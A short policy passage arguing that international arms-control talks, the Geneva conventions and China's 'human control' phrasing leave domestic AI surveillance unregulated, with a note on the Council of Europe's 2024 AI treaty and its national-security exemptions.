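None of these talks limits domestic surveillance. The Geneva convention regulates weapons in armed conflict and excludes riots and similar internal disturbances. A protocol could therefore ban an army from using a certain drone against enemy soldiers while still allowing police to use it at a demonstration. China's phrase about keeping AI under human control is broad enough to cover policing, but it would not restrict a system like the one in Xinjiang, where human officials decide whom to detain.

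In 2024, the Council of Europe, the human rights organization that includes the European Court of Human Rights, opened a binding treaty on AI and human rights for signature. The treaty covers government uses of AI, but it excludes national defense and lets countries that join exempt activities that protect their national security. Older human rights treaties still apply to surveillance, but they have no rules specific to AI.
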